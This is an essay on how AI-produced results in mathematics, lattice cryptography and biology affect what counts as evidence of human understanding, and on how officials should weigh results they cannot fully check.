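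Price told Scientific American that he "didn't know what the problem was" when he typed it in on an idle Monday afternoon. He sent the answer to Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, who realised that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman found the original proof "quite poor" and said that it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened it to make the main idea clearer.

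Price and Barreto also had help judging proofs. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that they routinely feed ChatGPT's solutions back to it and have it look for mistakes until its reply is that the proof seems correct. For Price's problem, Barreto also used another company's software to translate the proof into Lean and check it. The theorem is therefore certain, and mathematicians have learned something from it, but it is very weak evidence that the person who submitted it understands number theory. Several other people who submitted AI proofs to the Erdős problems website acknowledged this by telling readers that they weren't qualified to vouch for the proofs.

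A hypothetical example illustrates how the evidence has weakened. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 10,000 understand a field, and all 10,000 try to solve an open problem in it. Without AI, one in ten of those who understand the field succeeds, compared with one in 10,000 of the others. About ten of the solvers understand the field and about one doesn't, so solving the problem is strong evidence of understanding.

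Suppose that with AI, half of those who understand the field succeed, and so do 40% of the others. There are now 50 solvers who understand the field and 3,960 who don't. Only about 1.2% of the solvers understand it, barely more than the 1% in the whole group.

The same applies, to a lesser degree, to the scientists who now publish in more fields. Most of them have to answer awkward questions from referees and colleagues, and they probably learn a good deal by doing so. But AI can help with the answers too, so a paper in a new field is weaker evidence that its author understands the field than it was in 2020.

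### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would ask people to explain, without AI, why a result holds and what would break it. For Price's theorem, a good question is where the proof uses the condition that no number in the set divides another. The proof must use it somewhere, because without it the set could contain every whole number above a million, or above any other starting point, and the score would be infinite. Someone who understands the proof can find the step that fails for such a set, which a person who has only submitted it probably can't do.

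To measure breadth, researchers would need to ask such questions in several fields. They could recruit scientists who are about to enter a new field and randomly give half of them an AI tutor, while the others rely on books and colleagues. Everyone would take a test at the start and another a year later, both without AI. On each test, they might predict the result of an unfamiliar experiment, or find a bad assumption in a new paper and explain what depends on it. Specialists would grade the answers without knowing which group each person was in.

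The scientists should also take a test in their old field, in case learning a new one has weakened their knowledge of it. Some questions should require knowledge of both fields, such as whether a finding in one undermines an assumption in the other, because a scientist-philosopher has to see how fields fit together.

Keeping half the participants away from AI for a year would be difficult, and perhaps unfair to them, but a company could run a smaller version of the experiment in an afternoon. Procter & Gamble, for example, could have brought its commercial staff back a month later and asked them, without AI, whether some new technical proposals would work and why. If those who had used AI did no better than those who hadn't, the breadth of their earlier proposals came from the tool.

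## What people need to understand before acting on an AI result

Procter & Gamble could have waited a month to find out whether its staff understood their own proposals. People who run banks, hospitals and governments often have to act on an AI result much sooner, before anyone fully understands it. How much they need to know depends on what they are deciding.

A person can know four separate things about a result:

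1. that it is true
2. what follows from it
3. how it works
4. where it stops applying

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors soon knew that it relieved pain and fever. Nobody knew how until 1971, when John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Around 1980, researchers linked its use in children with flu or chickenpox to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain and liver. They found the link by comparing sick children with healthier ones, and nothing in Vane's explanation had suggested it. Before giving a child aspirin, a parent needs to know about Reye's syndrome but not about prostaglandins.

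Scientists who use AlphaFold also have to know its limits. The astrobiologist Walker (2025) points out in *The Death Of The Scientist* that AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without explaining the physics or the steps of folding, so many scientists don't consider the folding problem solved. AlphaFold works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids that life on Earth uses. Meteorites contain hundreds of others, and nobody has the data to extend AlphaFold to proteins that use them. This limit doesn't affect a biologist looking up an ordinary human protein, but it matters to someone studying what life elsewhere might be made of.

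### A result that outsiders could check

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography. This kind of encryption hides a secret in a high-dimensional grid that is easy to navigate with the right key and very hard without it. Governments want people to adopt it because a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. The main result was a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, like those underlying two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Record's "AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say" (December 2026) reports that the proofs came with Lean versions, so outsiders could confirm the theorems without trusting Anthropic.

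But a bank can know that the theorems are true and still not know whether its encryption is safe. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts, addressed that question the same day in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic had shown several of the experts the results two weeks earlier. The panel concluded that, against current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Even against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms.

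The new attack can be both better and more expensive because "better" describes what happens as the problem grows. Suppose an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, and a new one takes:

2^(20 × (log₂ n)²)

At n = 256, the new attack takes 2^1280 steps and the old one only 2^256. At n = 65,536, the new attack takes 2^5120 steps and the old one 2^65,536. These figures come from formulas I made up, but the real attack also gains its advantage as n grows. The standards increase security by adding more components while keeping n at 256, so the stronger versions are no closer to the sizes at which the attack does well.

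The panel therefore told people where the result stops applying, but that limit could change. Its members expect someone to improve the attack soon, and they don't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Specialists need to know how the attack works to investigate this. They may also need AI, since the panel used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate the resources it requires.

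Officials and engineers don't need to understand as much. The panel advised them to continue moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. It also told them to choose the highest security level they can support, and to design systems that let them replace one scheme with another quickly. This is good advice whether or not the attack improves, so they can follow it without reading the papers. Most other people only need to install updates.

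The phrase "provably secure" could still mislead an official. Such proofs usually show that breaking a system is hard if some other problem is hard, so they are worth little if that problem turns out to be easy. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), a cryptographer complained that a 2012 paper had claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" by assuming that certain problems about structured lattices are hard, an assumption no expert would now advocate relying on. Lean could check every step of such a proof without detecting a bad assumption. Anthropic, too, now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

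### A result the public had to take on trust

Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods. They had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

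| Question | Lattice results | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Are they real? | Anyone with a suitable computer can check the proofs | Outsiders rely on the companies and on government agencies |
| What should people do? | Keep moving to the new standards | Move to them sooner |
| How do they work? | Specialists can read the papers | Only people with access know |
| Where do they stop applying? | An expert panel has explained this in public | The companies say they don't affect the new standards |

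There are good reasons to believe the companies. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat..." (December 2026). The companies also plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule, which they would be unlikely to do just for publicity. Two competitors found weaknesses separately, but this is weaker evidence because they didn't say whether they had found the same ones.

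The public has much less information about how serious the weaknesses are. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both could be right if, for example, an attack were so expensive that only a few targets were worth it, but that is a guess.

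An official can often act despite this uncertainty. Suppose switching a year early would cost a bank an extra $2 million, and a successful attack during that year would cost it $500 million. Switching early is worthwhile if the attack it would prevent has more than a 0.4% chance of happening, so the bank's managers can seriously doubt the warning and still follow it. But they do have to believe that the new system doesn't share the old one's weakness, or they would be wasting the money. The companies say it doesn't, because the new standards rely on different mathematical principles. That is plausible, but a cryptographer who doesn't know what the weaknesses are can't confirm it.

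Most citizens have little to decide, but bitcoin owners have a decision to make. They authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, and the companies didn't say whether their findings affect that mathematics. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders needed to know how far the weaknesses extend, but nobody who knew would tell them.

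The companies were probably still right to withhold the details. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Researchers had been able to test HAWK for weaknesses since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review, but its team withdrew it 17 hours after the announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. The team had known about the attack for weeks, so it had time to check it. Because HAWK was only a candidate, publishing the attack helped specialists without putting anyone's data at risk. Publishing an attack on encryption that people already use would also help criminals.

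Cryptographers know how to prove that something is true without revealing why. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies quote in defence of their research, invented zero-knowledge proofs with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff. For example, you can convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and you would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

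In principle, the companies could prove in a similar way that they have a valid attack. But they would have to say what it attacks, which would show attackers where to look. It would be simpler to let independent cryptographers read the findings in confidence and publish a verdict. The review panel has already asked AI companies to share more with cryptographers, including what they tried and which systems withstood the attempts. The public would still have to trust someone's word, but it would have the cryptographers' verdict as well as the claims of the companies and the governments they brief.

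### No proof checker for an enzyme

In biology, outsiders can't settle whether a claim is true by running a program, even after full publication. In September Anthropic announced that its agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes an enzyme of a type that copies RNA into DNA, along with a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

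Anyone with the DNA sequence can easily check some of this by counting the repeats. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that Anthropic's scientists also ran laboratory tests, which showed that the virus copies the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on these RNAs. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), last revised on 28 October, still lists the enzyme's function as unknown.

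Anthropic argues that the system is worth studying because only a handful of known systems share its features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That resemblance is a good reason to do more experiments, but it is weak evidence that the system will lead to a new gene-editing tool.

Suppose biologists mix the enzyme with one of the short RNAs and no DNA appears. The enzyme may not copy that RNA, or it may need the partner protein or a different temperature, or it may have lost its activity during purification. If DNA does appear, a contaminating enzyme may have made it, so they have to repeat the test with a deliberately broken version of the enzyme. Each experiment rules out a few explanations. Lean can check a proof from the code alone, but biologists have to test the enzyme to find out what it does.

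These tests are also much slower than the search. Constantin reports that the agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. If one laboratory needed six months to work out what each system does, it would need nine and a half years for all of them.

Some biologists objected to calling the result a discovery. According to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), one of them wrote in a viral post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. This seems right when it comes to acting on the result. A doctor can't use an enzyme until somebody finds out what it does, whereas mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis without knowing why it is true.

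Who found the pattern first is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that an expert at the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. Anthropic denies that it learned from his conversations. If the Copenhagen team did find the same pattern, that is further evidence that the pattern is real, whoever deserves the credit, but not that the system has any particular function.

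### What science is for

People still did the experiments on the enzyme, but machines may eventually do those too. Walker agrees with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend that there is no universal scientific method. In her account, scientists mostly invoke one when they write for peer review, and methods have historically come after the discoveries they are supposed to produce. She thinks automation would seem inevitable if science were only a method of observing, guessing, testing and analysing, since AI can already do many of these steps. Her account weakens the argument that AI must replace scientists because it can follow their method, but it doesn't show AI couldn't also work in the less orderly way scientists do.

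Kempes and Krakauer add in Nautilus that nobody can predict the long-term benefits of scientific understanding. They also compare science with mechanical watches, which makes understanding look more like a luxury than it is. Many modern wristwatches contain a tourbillon only to show off the watchmaker's skill, though the mechanism was invented in 1795 to correct for the effect of gravity on pocket watches. But someone had to understand the lattice attack to explain why banks didn't need to abandon the new standards.

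Ball argues that producing proofs is only part of mathematics, and that people have to interpret and explain them. The lattice results support the first claim, because officials could make little use of the theorems until the panel interpreted them. But the panel needed AI to estimate the resources the attack would require, so people may not always do the interpreting. People would still have to decide which consequences matter to them, as Braverman says of theorems.

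### What a broadly educated person adds

The panel's members answered a question about cryptography. An official who has to decide which data to protect first also needs to know about other subjects, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once a method becomes available. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as an inequality:

x + y > z

The data must stay secret for x years, switching to safer encryption will take y years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption z years from now. If x + y is greater than z, attackers will be able to read some of the data while it still needs to be secret.

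Suppose attackers will be able to break the old encryption in 15 years and switching to a new system takes three. A hospital's genetic records might need to stay secret for 50 years. Adding the three years for switching gives 53, far more than 15, so the hospital should hurry. A shop's card details are useless once the cards expire, perhaps after four years, and adding three gives seven, which is less than 15. A cryptographer can estimate when the old encryption will be broken, but knows no more than anyone else about how long a genetic record could embarrass a patient or the patient's children. Someone who knows a little about both encryption and genetic records is more likely to think of asking how long the records must stay secret.

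However, once somebody has written down the inequality, the hospital can ask three specialists for the numbers and add two of them. A government could put a doctor and a lawyer on its panel, or have an AI system suggest what the cryptographers have overlooked. The warning about bad assumptions in lattice cryptography came from a specialist, and general education would not help anyone check the withheld weaknesses.

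Writers who cover many fields also get details wrong. Ball was an editor at *Nature* for many years and has written more than 25 books on science, but he wrote in his essay that the Riemann proof came with a 250,000-page document. Alpöge had called that number a joke a week earlier.

I think these objections are mostly right when the decision is already well defined. A broadly educated person is more useful when a claim moves from one field to another and its words change meaning. In September a minister could have read that AI had solved a famous problem about fluids and, two weeks later, that it had discovered an enzyme system. The fluids result was a finished theorem, but the enzyme system was a pattern that biologists had only begun to study. A minister who knows roughly how each field supports its claims would ask the mathematician whether the formal statement matches the headline, the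 cryptographer what the security proof assumes, and the biologist what anyone has seen the enzyme do. Asking these questions takes no expertise, and a specialist will have to answer them, but the minister has to know enough to notice when the specialist avoids the question.
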